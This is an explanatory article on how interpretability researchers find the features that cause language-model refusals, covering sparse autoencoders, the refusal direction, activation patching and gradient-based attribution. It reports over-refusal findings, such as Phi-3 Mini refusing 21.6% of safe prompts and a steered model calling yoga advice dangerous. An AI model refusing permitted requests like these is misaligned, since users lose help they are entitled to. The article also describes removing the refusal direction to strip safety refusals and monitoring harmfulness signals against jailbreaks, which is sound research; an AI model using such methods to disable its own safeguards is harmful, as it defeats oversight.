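# Finding the features that cause a language model to refuse, with attribution scores and circuit tracing

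## Refusal, internal features and what it means to cause an output

Refusal is the behaviour in which a language model declines a request, usually with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to harm and to answer the rest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) try to find the parts of the model that cause a refusal. They mostly work with *features*, which are directions in the model's internal activity. Each feature is active on few inputs and often matches a concept that a person could name, such as poison or legal advice. Many features are active during any one refusal, but only some of them cause it. Attribution scores estimate how much each feature contributed to a chosen output, and circuit tracing follows those contributions from feature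 to feature through the model.

Models sometimes refuse requests they should answer, which is one reason to look for the causes of refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21.6% of the safe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark with questions such as how to kill a Python process. A developer who knows which feature produced such a refusal can check whether the model reacts to the danger or just to the word "kill". Knowing the causes would also help people who monitor models in use or study what safety training changed.

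### From text to the next token

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces every reply, including refusals.

Within a single run, the model keeps a vector of numbers for each token, the *residual stream*. It starts as a representation of the token itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part (for "multilayer perceptron", a small network of artificial neurons) processes each token's vector separately. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of layer *l* at token *i* like this, leaving out details such as normalisation:

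$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is a sum of contributions. This lets us ask how much any one part contributed. But later layers also take earlier contributions as input, so a contribution can affect the output by many routes.

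After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score per possible next token, its *logit*. A function named softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. It follows that for any two tokens *a* and *b*,

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \mathrm{logit}_a - \mathrm{logit}_b$$

so the difference between two logits fixes how strongly the model favours one token over the other. Anything that raises both by the same amount leaves that preference where it was.

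### Why neurons are hard to read, and what a sparse autoencoder does

A single neuron is rarely a good place to look for the cause of a refusal, because neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, gives the example of one neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, depending on context.

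The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If a network stores each concept as a direction, and only a few concepts come up in any one text, it can store many more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. The directions then need not line up with individual neurons. This account is plausible and most researchers in the field use it, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition.

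A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a tool for recovering the directions. Researchers take the model's activity *x* at one place, typically the residual stream at some layer, and train a separate small network to rebuild it from a large dictionary of directions, using few of them at a time. In the notation of Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, the result is a decomposition:

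$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here *vᵢ* is the direction of feature *i* (its "decoder direction"), *fᵢ(x)* is its *activation*, which measures how strongly the feature is present at this token, *b* is a constant bias, and *ε(x)* is the error, the part of *x* that the dictionary failed to rebuild. In the basic design, an encoder computes each activation as a weighted sum of the entries of *x*, with negative results set to zero. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to exactly zero.

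*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The features were often very specific, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and many responded to the same concept in several languages. In a study of a far smaller model by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons.

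The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activity, which leaves up to 35% in the error term, outside any feature. If part of a refusal's cause is in the error term, no list of features will include it.

### Refusal and its first token

A model trained only on raw text mostly predicts text. Reliable refusal comes from the next stage, when developers fine-tune the model on examples and human preferences. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that models without this fine-tuning already refuse to a substantial degree, so fine-tuning seems to amplify an existing tendency.

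Trained refusals are formulaic. Each model tends to open them with one of a few phrases, many of which begin with the token "I", as in "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Arditi and colleagues used this to measure refusal without generating whole replies. They added up the probabilities of a model's typical refusal-opening tokens at the point where the reply starts to get a sum *P*, and used log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) as the refusal metric. For one of Google's Gemma models, the single token "I" was enough to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared "I" with "Here", the opening of a compliant "Here are the steps". The *target metric* is the output quantity that a researcher chooses to explain. For refusals it is very often based on opening tokens, such as the logit of "I" minus the logit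 of "Here".

The first token is only a stand-in for refusal, however. "I" also begins "I can help with that", and a reply that opens helpfully can still contain a refusal later on. Yeo and colleagues say that one token cannot accurately identify a refusal, and they also check their features on full generated replies. A cause of the first token is a good candidate for a cause of the refusal, but researchers still have to test whether it is one.

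### The refusal direction and its complications

Most later work starts from a simple result that Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024. They averaged a model's residual-stream activity over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones. The difference is a single direction, the *refusal direction*. In all 13 open chat models they examined, with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction from the activity sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one model that was asked for health benefits of yoga replied that such information could be dangerous.

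The paper described its result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, which might be refusal, "harm" or "danger". Later work has complicated both the idea that there is a single direction and the idea that it represents refusal.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that each control refusal, and cones (regions in which every direction has this effect). They also showed that two perpendicular directions can still influence each other after later layers process them, so directions at right angles don't necessarily correspond to separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues computed directions for 11 sets of prompts that call for some form of non-compliance, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. The directions differed considerably, with typical cosine similarities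 of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect on *whether* the model refused. The choice of direction changed how it refused. One direction brought out remarks about not being human, for example, and another brought out moral judgement. Removing the safety direction mostly eliminated safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on several other kinds. Joad and colleagues also found a core of SAE features shared by all the kinds of refusal, plus a tail of specialised features.

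The other complication is that models may represent "this request is harmful" and "refuse now" along different directions, as *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a 2025 paper, argues. According to the LessWrong summary, at the last token of the user's instruction the model's internal states group by whether the request is harmful, and at the last token of the full prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse. To test the two directions separately, the researchers took harmless instructions and appended a question asking whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to flip the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The flip is more convincing evidence than the unchanged "No". Because "No" is also a natural way to start a refusal, the model could have kept that answer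 either because its judgement was unchanged or because it was pushed towards refusing words.

If the separation holds, a monitor that reads the harmfulness signal could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. The same researchers built one, and on persuasion-style jailbreak prompts to a Qwen2 model it reached 75% accuracy, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier. The separation also matters for checking safety training. In their tests, fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely altered its internal harmfulness signal, so a change in refusals need not mean a change in what the model recognises as harmful. *HARC* (2026) builds on this with a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together, so that the model refuses requests it recognises as harmful.

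In the search for what causes a refusal, the refusal direction mostly shows where contributions arrive. It gives little indication of which concept in a particular prompt triggered the refusal. Features are meant to identify that concept.

### Active, necessary, sufficient

People who call a feature a "refusal feature" may mean any of three things, none of which implies the others. They may mean that the feature is active when the model refuses, which is a correlation; that removing it stops the refusal, which is a claim of necessity; or that adding it produces a refusal, which is a claim of sufficiency.

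Suppose a user asks how to kill the mould on some bathroom tiles, and an over-cautious model refuses. A household-cleaning feature has an activation of 40 (all the numbers here are invented) and raises the logits of "I" and "Here" by 2 each. A feature for killing has an activation of only 6, but it raises "I" by 1.5 and lowers "Here" by 1. The rest of the model raises "Here" by 1 more than "I". The logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here" is then −1 + 0 + 2.5 = 1.5, which makes "I" about four and a half times as probable as "Here". Removing the cleaning feature leaves the difference at 1.5, but removing the much less active killing feature lowers it to −1, and the model answers the question.

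So the strongest feature on the prompt did nothing to bring about the refusal. It would be just as active if the user asked how to polish the tiles, which the model would happily explain. (It may well be a cause of something else, such as the word "bleach" turning up later in an answer. A feature is a cause of a particular output on a particular input, never a cause in general.)

Real models show the same gap. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and measured how removing each active feature in turn affected the answer, Sacramento. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers had two of the five largest effects, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects. Templeton and colleagues call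 this single-prompt example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that ranking features by activation can miss the steps the model used.

O'Brien and colleagues started with the features that were active on at least two tokens of one refusal by Phi-3 Mini, of which there were fewer than 100. They amplified candidates one by one and counted refusals on a set of test questions. A handful raised the refusal rate, while others that had been active in the same reply did not. They use a working definition in which a feature *mediates* a behaviour if intervening on it reliably changes the behaviour, which does not rule out other features having the same effect. Amplifying a feature can show that it is sufficient to raise the refusal rate, but not that the original refusal depended on it.

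A feature can be necessary for a refusal but not sufficient, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the difference with logic gates. If a model refuses only when a "dangerous substance" feature and a "wants instructions" feature are both active (an AND gate), removing either one stops the refusal, but adding only one to an innocent prompt does nothing. If either of two harm features is enough (an OR gate), adding one produces a refusal, but removing one when both are active changes nothing because the other is still there. In the OR case, an experimenter who only removed features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

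Something close to the OR case happens in practice. Some components stay inactive until another fails, then take over part of its work, which researchers call the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the loss, so removing the original component revealed only about 30% of its contribution. Joad and colleagues mention a 2026 report of such backups among refusal features. A small effect from removing a feature is therefore weak evidence that the feature is unimportant.

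Tests of sufficiency can also mislead, because the experimenter chooses how much of a feature to add and may add more than any real prompt would produce. In the experiments by Joad and colleagues, strong enough steering made the models refuse nearly everything, including benign requests. Such a result shows that a direction can cause refusal, but not that it did so on the prompt in question.

### Patching, ablation and the indirect effect

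*Activation patching* is the standard way to test such claims with values that the model produced. Heimersheim and Nanda explain it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activity, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites one part of that activity with the saved value. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that part carries information about the landmark. Both prompts are in English, are about a location and are completed by a place name, so the comparison holds these properties constant.

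Marks and colleagues give the measured quantity its formal definition, the *indirect effect* of a part *a* on a metric *m*:

$$\mathrm{IE}(m; a; x_{\text{clean}}, x_{\text{patch}}) = m\big(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\big) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

The "do" means the experimenter sets *a* to the value it had on the other prompt and lets everything after it run as usual. In their example, the clean input is "The teacher", the other is "The teachers", and *m* is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A neuron that encodes grammatical number will have a large effect on *m*, because giving it its plural value pushes the model towards "are".

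For refusal, Yeo and colleagues pair a request for the steps to build a bomb with the same sentence about a cake. If the metric *m* is the logit of "I" minus that of "Here", a feature that helps cause the refusal has a negative indirect effect, because replacing its value on the bomb request with its value on the cake request lowers *m*. Some papers flip the metric so that causes of refusal have positive effects, so it is worth checking the sign convention before comparing their numbers.

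Copying a value from the harmless run into the harmful one tests whether the original value was necessary for the refusal. Copying in the other direction tests whether the harmful run's value is sufficient to cause a refusal. This second test uses a strength that a real prompt produced, which most steering does not.

*Ablation* means removing a part or setting it to some baseline, and there are different ideas of what "removed" should mean:

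- **Zero ablation** sets the activation to zero. It needs only one prompt. For a neuron, zero has no special meaning, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, warns that zeroing components puts a network in a state it never meets in normal use. For an SAE feature the worry is smaller, since zero is its ordinary value on most inputs, though perhaps not on inputs like this one.
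- **Mean ablation** sets the activation to its average over a dataset. This removes what is particular to the prompt and keeps what is typical, so the answer depends on which dataset supplied the average.
- **Swap ablation**, or resample ablation, uses the value from another prompt, which makes it the same thing as patching from the harmless run into the harmful one.

Heimersheim and Nanda generally recommend swapping because it disturbs the model least and controls for the most. But it finds only what differs between the two prompts. The bomb and cake prompts both ask for a list of steps, so a feature for step-by-step instructions will have much the same value in both runs. Swapping it will show almost no effect, even if the refusal partly depends on it. Zero ablation could reveal that dependence. A claim that a feature has no effect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what value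 replaced the feature's own.

All these tests require a separate run of the model for each feature. With up to 300 active features per token in a single dictionary, a fifty-token prompt could take about 15,000 runs. Researchers therefore usually start with attribution, which uses gradients to estimate every feature's effect in a few passes, and then ablate only the features with the highest scores.

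## The gradient-times-activation score

Suppose a feature has activation *aᵢ* at some token, and we want to know how much the target metric *m* would fall if that activation dropped to a baseline value *āᵢ*, such as zero or the feature's average. Running the model again with the new value gives the exact answer. Attribution estimates it without the extra run by assuming that *m* changes linearly with the activation. It multiplies the change in activation, *aᵢ* − *āᵢ*, by the gradient of *m* with respect to the activation at its current value.

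### Deriving the score

In symbols, the estimate is

$$m(a_i) - m(\bar a_i) \;\approx\; (a_i - \bar a_i)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

The right-hand side is the first-order term of a Taylor series, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point. It leaves out the higher-order terms, which account for curvature, so the estimate is exact if *m* is linear between the two values but can be badly off if *m* curves.

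The slope comes from the sparse autoencoder's decomposition. Write *dᵢ* for the decoder direction of feature *i*, so that the activity *x* is the sum of all the *aᵢdᵢ* plus a bias and an error term. Raising *aᵢ* by a small amount *h* shifts *x* by *h* times *dᵢ*. The gradient ∇ₓ*m* is a vector that lists how fast *m* changes with each entry of *x*, and the chain rule of calculus gives

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i} = d_i \cdot \nabla_x m$$

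where the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The attribution score *sᵢ* follows, here for any baseline and then for a baseline of zero:

$$s_i = (a_i - \bar a_i)\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m), \qquad s_i = a_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

A positive score means that the feature raised *m* on this input. (The indirect effect subtracts in the opposite order, so it has the opposite sign.)

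The gradient covers every route from *x* to the output through the later layers, but the calculation holds the other features and the error term at *x* fixed. Marks and colleagues note that if the software computes the error as *x* minus the reconstruction, any rise in a feature's activation produces an equal and opposite change in the error, so every slope is zero. They therefore make the software treat the error as a constant at this step. The error term has its own score, *ε* · ∇ₓ*m*, which is the part of the estimate that no feature accounts for.

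Since every part of *x* shares the same gradient, the scores of all the features, the bias and the error at one place add up to *x* · ∇ₓ*m*. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that scores can be added this way only within a layer. A component in a later layer may just pass on what an earlier one supplied, so adding their scores would count the same contribution twice.

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses the average over a large set of prompts as the baseline. It also simplifies the score by ignoring the encoder and replacing the feature's activation with the projection of the whole activity vector onto *dᵢ*. The projection is not quite the same as the activation, because decoder directions are not all at right angles and the projection also includes some of any other feature that points partly the same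 way.

The advantage of this score is that it takes far less compute than ablating each feature. One forward pass gives the activations, and one backward pass (the standard procedure for computing gradients, which takes about twice as much compute) gives the gradient at every layer and token. Each feature's score then takes only a dot product and a multiplication. For a fifty-token prompt, this replaces about 15,000 ablation runs with the equivalent of three forward passes. Comparing two prompts takes one more forward pass. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for testing every attention head at every token of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. He concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible experimenter would start with coarse ablations and refine only the ones that mattered.

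### From pixels to features

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) traces the score back to saliency maps, which use the gradient of an image classifier's output to show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Later researchers multiplied the gradient by the pixel's value and called the result gradient × input. Nanda applied the same calculation to a language model's internal activations, with the activation's value on a second prompt as the baseline. He presented it as a substitute for activation patching that needs less compute, hence the name *attribution patching*. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy) extended the approximation from components to the connections between them.

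In March 2024, Marks and colleagues applied this score to sparse autoencoder features, as did a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), whose results are meant to be treated like remarks at a lab meeting. The note first uses the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", with the logit of "basketball" minus that of "golf" as the target. Among the features active at "Jordan", the one with clearly the highest score responds to words such as "layup" and "half-court". The same procedure found a baseball feature for Babe Ruth and a tennis feature for Serena Williams.

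A less expected feature, which responds to the ends of names such as "Judas Priest", also scored well for Jordan and Ruth but not for Williams. The researchers guessed that the model needs the full name to recognise the first two, but that "Serena" alone is enough. They tested this by changing the surnames to Smith. The model kept its original answer in exactly the cases where the name-ending feature had scored low. This is decent evidence for the score because it led to a correct prediction about different prompts, though they checked only a handful of athletes.

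Unlike a pixel, a feature has roughly the same meaning wherever it is active, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing can average its scores over tokens and prompts to reduce noise. But the scores can cancel if a feature raises *m* at one token and lowers it at another. Marks and colleagues keep a separate score for each token position when their prompts follow a fixed template, and otherwise sum the scores over positions before averaging over prompts.

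### A worked example

Take a user who asks how to kill a Python process, and let *m* be the logit of "I" minus the logit of "Here". Suppose three features are active, with these invented numbers:

| Feature | Activation | Slope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Programming | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Technical help | 3 | −0.4 | −1.2 |

The programming feature is the most active but matters least. Its slope is close to zero because its direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so adding more of it hardly moves the model towards either token. The killing feature is less than half as active but has ten times the score. The technical-help feature worked against the refusal, and *m* would be an estimated 1.2 higher without it. Sorting features by absolute score puts it second, which is fine as long as the reader notices that its score is negative.

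The scores depend on the baseline. If the killing feature averages 1 over a comparison set, its mean-ablation score is (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5. If the comparison set consists of programming questions, on which the programming feature averages 10, the programming feature's score is zero.

### Redundancy and double counting

Adding up scores like these is tempting, and it can go wrong even when each score is correct. Let two features both have activation 1, and consider two invented metrics:

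$$m_{\text{capped}} = 5\min(1,\; a_1 + a_2), \qquad m_{\text{threshold}} = 5\max(0,\; a_1 + a_2 - 1)$$

Both metrics equal 5 at this point. The capped metric rises until the activations total 1 and then stays flat. Here they total 2, so the slope is zero and both features score 0. Yet removing both would take *m* from 5 to 0. This is the OR gate again, and a ranking by score would put both features at the bottom.

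Like an AND gate, the threshold metric *m* stays at zero until the total reaches 1, then rises with a slope of 5. Each feature therefore scores 5, and the scores sum to 10, twice the value of *m*. Each score is correct on its own, because removing either feature takes *m* to zero, but the sum counts the same loss twice.

In both cases, the straight-line estimate correctly predicts the effect of removing one feature. Removal lowers the capped metric by 0 and the threshold metric by 5, so actually ablating the features one at a time would give the same numbers. Nanda expected this, arguing that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

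The estimate fails, though, for a single saturated feature. If *m* = 5·min(1, *a*) and *a* is 2, the score is 0, but removing the feature lowers *m* by 5. Dupre la Tour and Mossing warn that the approximation is poor on such plateaus. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found two kinds of failure that make attribution patching miss components that matter. One occurs when attention is saturated, meaning that a head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, so small changes have almost no effect but large ones might. Nanda notes that such misses are worse than false alarms. A researcher who ablates the top-scoring features will soon discard one that does nothing, but will never test one whose score was near zero.

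### Integrated gradients

A natural repair is to measure the slope all the way from the baseline to the actual value and take the average. This is the method of *integrated gradients*, which dates from 2017:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (a_i - \bar a_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\bigg|_{\bar a + \alpha(a - \bar a)}\, d\alpha$$

Here *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real activations. In the two-feature examples, with a baseline of zero, both activations equal *α* along the way and their total is 2*α*. The capped metric has a slope of 5 until *α* reaches one half and 0 afterwards, for an average of 2.5. For the threshold metric the slope is 0 in the first half and 5 in the second, and the average is again 2.5. So every feature scores 2.5:

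| | Capped | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one feature | 0 | 5 |
| Loss from removing both | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient times activation, each feature | 0 | 5 |
| Integrated gradients, each feature | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The scores now add up to the 5 that separates *m* from its baseline value, a property known as *completeness*, and the redundant features no longer score zero. But a feature that the model could lose without any change and a feature that it could not do without can both score 2.5, whereas their plain scores differ. An integrated-gradients score is best read as a feature's share of the credit for the total, and it doesn't predict the effect of ablating that feature alone.

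The fix also depends on moving both features together. If only one moves from 0 to 1 while the other is held at 1, the integral equals the effect of removing that feature alone, which is 0 under the capped metric and 5 under the threshold metric. Marks and colleagues can move many features in parallel, but not when one is downstream of another, so redundant features in different layers may still both get low scores.

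In papers on language models, "integrated gradients" can also refer to several different calculations, because researchers differ in what they interpolate. The original method varied a network's inputs and scored those inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three adaptations for internal components. *Conductance* varies the prompt's input vectors and credits a component with the part of the effect that flows through it. A similar method averages the component's gradient over the steps, then multiplies that average by the component's total change. This gives nearly the same result if the component changes at a steady rate. Marks and colleagues vary the component's own activation, as though it were an input. These adaptations don't necessarily keep the guarantees of the original method.

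Marks and colleagues approximate the integral with ten evenly spaced steps. They compared the estimates with real interventions on 30 sentences in Pythia-70M, a very small model. Plain attribution was generally good but underestimated effects in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. Integrated gradients is hard to run on larger models because it needs so much compute. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, put the requirement at about 25 GPU-days per task for models with 8 billion or more parameters.

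### Estimating the error from curvature

Zhang and Wang propose to measure how wrong a plain estimate is likely to be. If a patch changes an activation by *δ*, the error of the straight-line estimate is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\, \delta + \text{(a smaller remainder)}$$

where *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of *m*, which describe how its slope changes. Two backward passes are enough to compute the first term. Its size divided by the size of the original estimate gives a reliability score. Well below 1, the estimate is sound. Around 1, the error may be as large as the estimate.

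For example, let *m* = 5·tanh(*a*), which levels off at 5, and let *a* = 2. Removing the feature lowers *m* by 4.8, but the plain score is only 0.7. The curvature term adds 1.4, which brings the estimate to 2.1, still less than half the true effect. The reliability score is 1.9, a clear sign that the plain score is unreliable here. In such cases, Zhang and Wang split the change into several steps and correct each one, which reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B. They suggest computing the plain score for every component, since it takes less compute, and correcting only the components that the reliability score flags.

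Zhang and Wang's main finding is that the error comes mainly from the curvature of the whole network, rather than from the component under study, such as a bend in a neuron's own response curve. The network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting for the local curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving the estimate uncorrected. So looking at a feature by itself does not show whether its score is trustworthy.

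However, the method assumes a smooth metric. The capped and threshold metrics are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the corner, and the reliability score would not signal a problem. Zhang and Wang also leave the extra curvature from a sparse autoencoder's encoder to future work.

### Relevance propagation

*Relevance propagation* needs only one backward pass, like the plain score, but replaces the ordinary gradient with a coefficient computed by different rules. The original method starts from the output and divides its value among the components of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. Jafari and colleagues built these rules into attribution patching under the name RelP, which still multiplies a change in activation by the coefficient.

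In code, this mostly means running the model forward as usual, then treating certain quantities as constants on the backward pass, fixed at the values they had on this prompt: the divisor in each normalisation step, the weights that decide which tokens each attention head reads from, and the ratio of output to input in each neuron's response curve. The result is a nearly linear model that gives the same output on this prompt. Because the attention weights are fixed, a feature's score includes its effect on the information the attention heads carry, but not its effect on where the model attends.

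The model is only nearly linear because most current models have gated MLP layers, which multiply two functions of the same input. Arora and colleagues show that gradient times input counts such a product twice. In the simplest case, *h* = *x*², the output at *x* = 3 is 9 and the slope is 6, so slope times input is 18. In a deep model the score would double at every gated MLP on a path, so three of them would multiply it by eight. The *half rule* corrects this by halving the gradient at each multiplication. Arora and colleagues prove that the scores then satisfy completeness.

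Whether this helps with redundancy depends on how the network computes the metric. If a single response curve produces the capped metric from the total activation of 2, the ratio of output to input is 5/2, so each feature scores 2.5. The same is true of the threshold metric. These scores match integrated gradients with a tenth of the backward passes. But a network could also compute the threshold metric by applying a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, to *a*₁ + *a*₂ − 1. The ReLU's input and output are then both 1, so the frozen ratio is 1 and each feature scores 5 again. The constant −1 scores −5, which makes the total right, but the feature scores still count the loss twice. If the network computes the capped metric as 5 − 5·ReLU(1 − *a*₁ − *a*₂), the frozen ratio is zero, so both features score 0 and the constant 5 gets the whole score. The equations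 in the proof by Arora and colleagues contain no such constants.

RelP's experimental results are good but uneven. Jafari and colleagues compared each method's scores with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. This is the paper's most striking result, and the improvement for attention outputs was smaller. On sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as ten-step integrated gradients.

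Arora and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama 3.1 8B by testing how well the top-scoring components alone could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. RelP was better in almost every setting and needed only about 200 neurons for a near-perfect match. For sparse autoencoder features, it was slightly better on MLP outputs and no better on the residual stream, where Yeo and colleagues looked for refusal features. On a separate benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP and plain attribution patching both had an average error of 0.08, compared with 0.74 for random selection.

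Researchers have nevertheless used RelP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it to trace neurons related to distress in Google's Gemma 3 27B. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), Yao, Boguraev and colleagues call it a "hypothesis generator" and use interventions to test the neurons it selects.

### What could change the output and what did

Some researchers rank features by the slope alone. Suppose that in the Python example a malware feature has a slope of 0.9 and an activation of 0. It has the steepest slope of the four, so turning it up would push the model towards refusing faster than turning up any of the others. But it wasn't active, so it played no part in the refusal and its score is zero.

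Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using the gradient to find features to steer with, and attribution to find the features that caused a completion. They therefore think attribution works best on text that the model itself produced. If a researcher writes a refusal and feeds it to a model that would have answered the question, the features with high scores favour the refusal but did not cause it, because the model did not write it.

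The slope also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Doubling the length of *dᵢ* and halving *aᵢ* describes the same activity and leaves the score unchanged, but it doubles the slope. Marks and colleagues avoid this problem by giving every decoder direction length 1.

With a mean baseline, the distinction is slightly less clear because an inactive feature can have a nonzero score. If the malware feature averages 0.2 across ordinary prompts but is inactive on this prompt, its score is (0 − 0.2) × 0.9 = −0.18. This means the absence of malware made this refusal slightly less likely than on a typical prompt. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the zero baseline is probably better for finding what triggered a refusal.

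### Choosing what to explain

Every score is relative to a target metric, and changing the metric can reorder the features. In the refused question about mould on bathroom tiles, if the target is the logit of "I" alone, the cleaning feature scores 2 and the killing feature scores 1.5. If the target is the difference between the two logits, the cleaning feature scores 0, because it raises both logits equally, and the killing feature scores 2.5.

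A logit difference cancels any effect that is the same for both tokens. Anthropic compared basketball with golf for this reason, to leave out features that favour sports in general. Nanda adds that the logit difference is close to a linear function of the final residual stream, which suits a linear approximation. However, the scores depend on the choice of second token. "Here" is a natural way to introduce a list, so a feature for lists may seem to oppose refusal when it only favours starting an answer with "Here".

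Probabilities bring in the softmax. Write *z* for logits and *p* for probabilities, with *k* running over all tokens. The gradient of a log probability is

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{I}} = \nabla z_{\text{I}} - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

so this target compares "I" with a weighted average of every possible token. When the model is nearly certain to say "I", that average consists almost entirely of "I" itself, and all the scores shrink towards zero. The plain probability ranks features in the same order on any one prompt, because its gradient is just *p* times the one above. Averages over many prompts come out differently. A probability changes with its own logit at a rate of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99%, so a borderline prompt counts some 25 times as much as a clear refusal.

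Yeo and colleagues use a difference between two probabilities, which shrinks in the same way. Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds of the refusal openings against everything else, which does not shrink this way and needs no comparison token. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that the choice of metric can also change the conclusions of experiments that patch activations directly instead of estimating the effects with gradients.

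For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues used the sum of the five highest logits as the target. They grouped some of the high-scoring neurons by meaning and steered each group. Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the concept of a state. One possible reason is that a group of neurons can add to the sum of the five logits without affecting which is largest.

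Yeo and colleagues found one-token targets misleading for refusal. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead explain the whole reply, using the loss on a complete text, which is the sum of −log *p* over its tokens. They negate the score so that features that make the text more likely score positively. This target can capture a refusal that opens unusually or comes in the third sentence. It also raises the score of every feature that helps predict the rest of the text, including its topic, grammar and tone. To remove these effects, they sample a second completion of the same prompt without the behaviour in question, subtract its scores, and average over many such pairs. The second completion serves as the baseline, as "Here" does in a logit difference, and needs to be chosen as carefully. If the refusals are short and the comparison answers are long, features for brevity may score as causes of refusal.

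## Transcoders and attribution graphs

Attribution scores rank features by their effect on an output, but they don't show how the features affected each other. If a killing feature and a harmful-request feature both score highly on a refused prompt, the killing feature may have activated the harmful-request feature, or the two may have contributed to the refusal independently. To find out, researchers can use an *attribution graph*, which maps each feature's contribution to every later feature and to the output for one prompt.

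### Links that change with the prompt

Marks and colleagues built such graphs from SAE features. But there is usually at least one MLP layer between one SAE feature and a later one, and MLPs are nonlinear.

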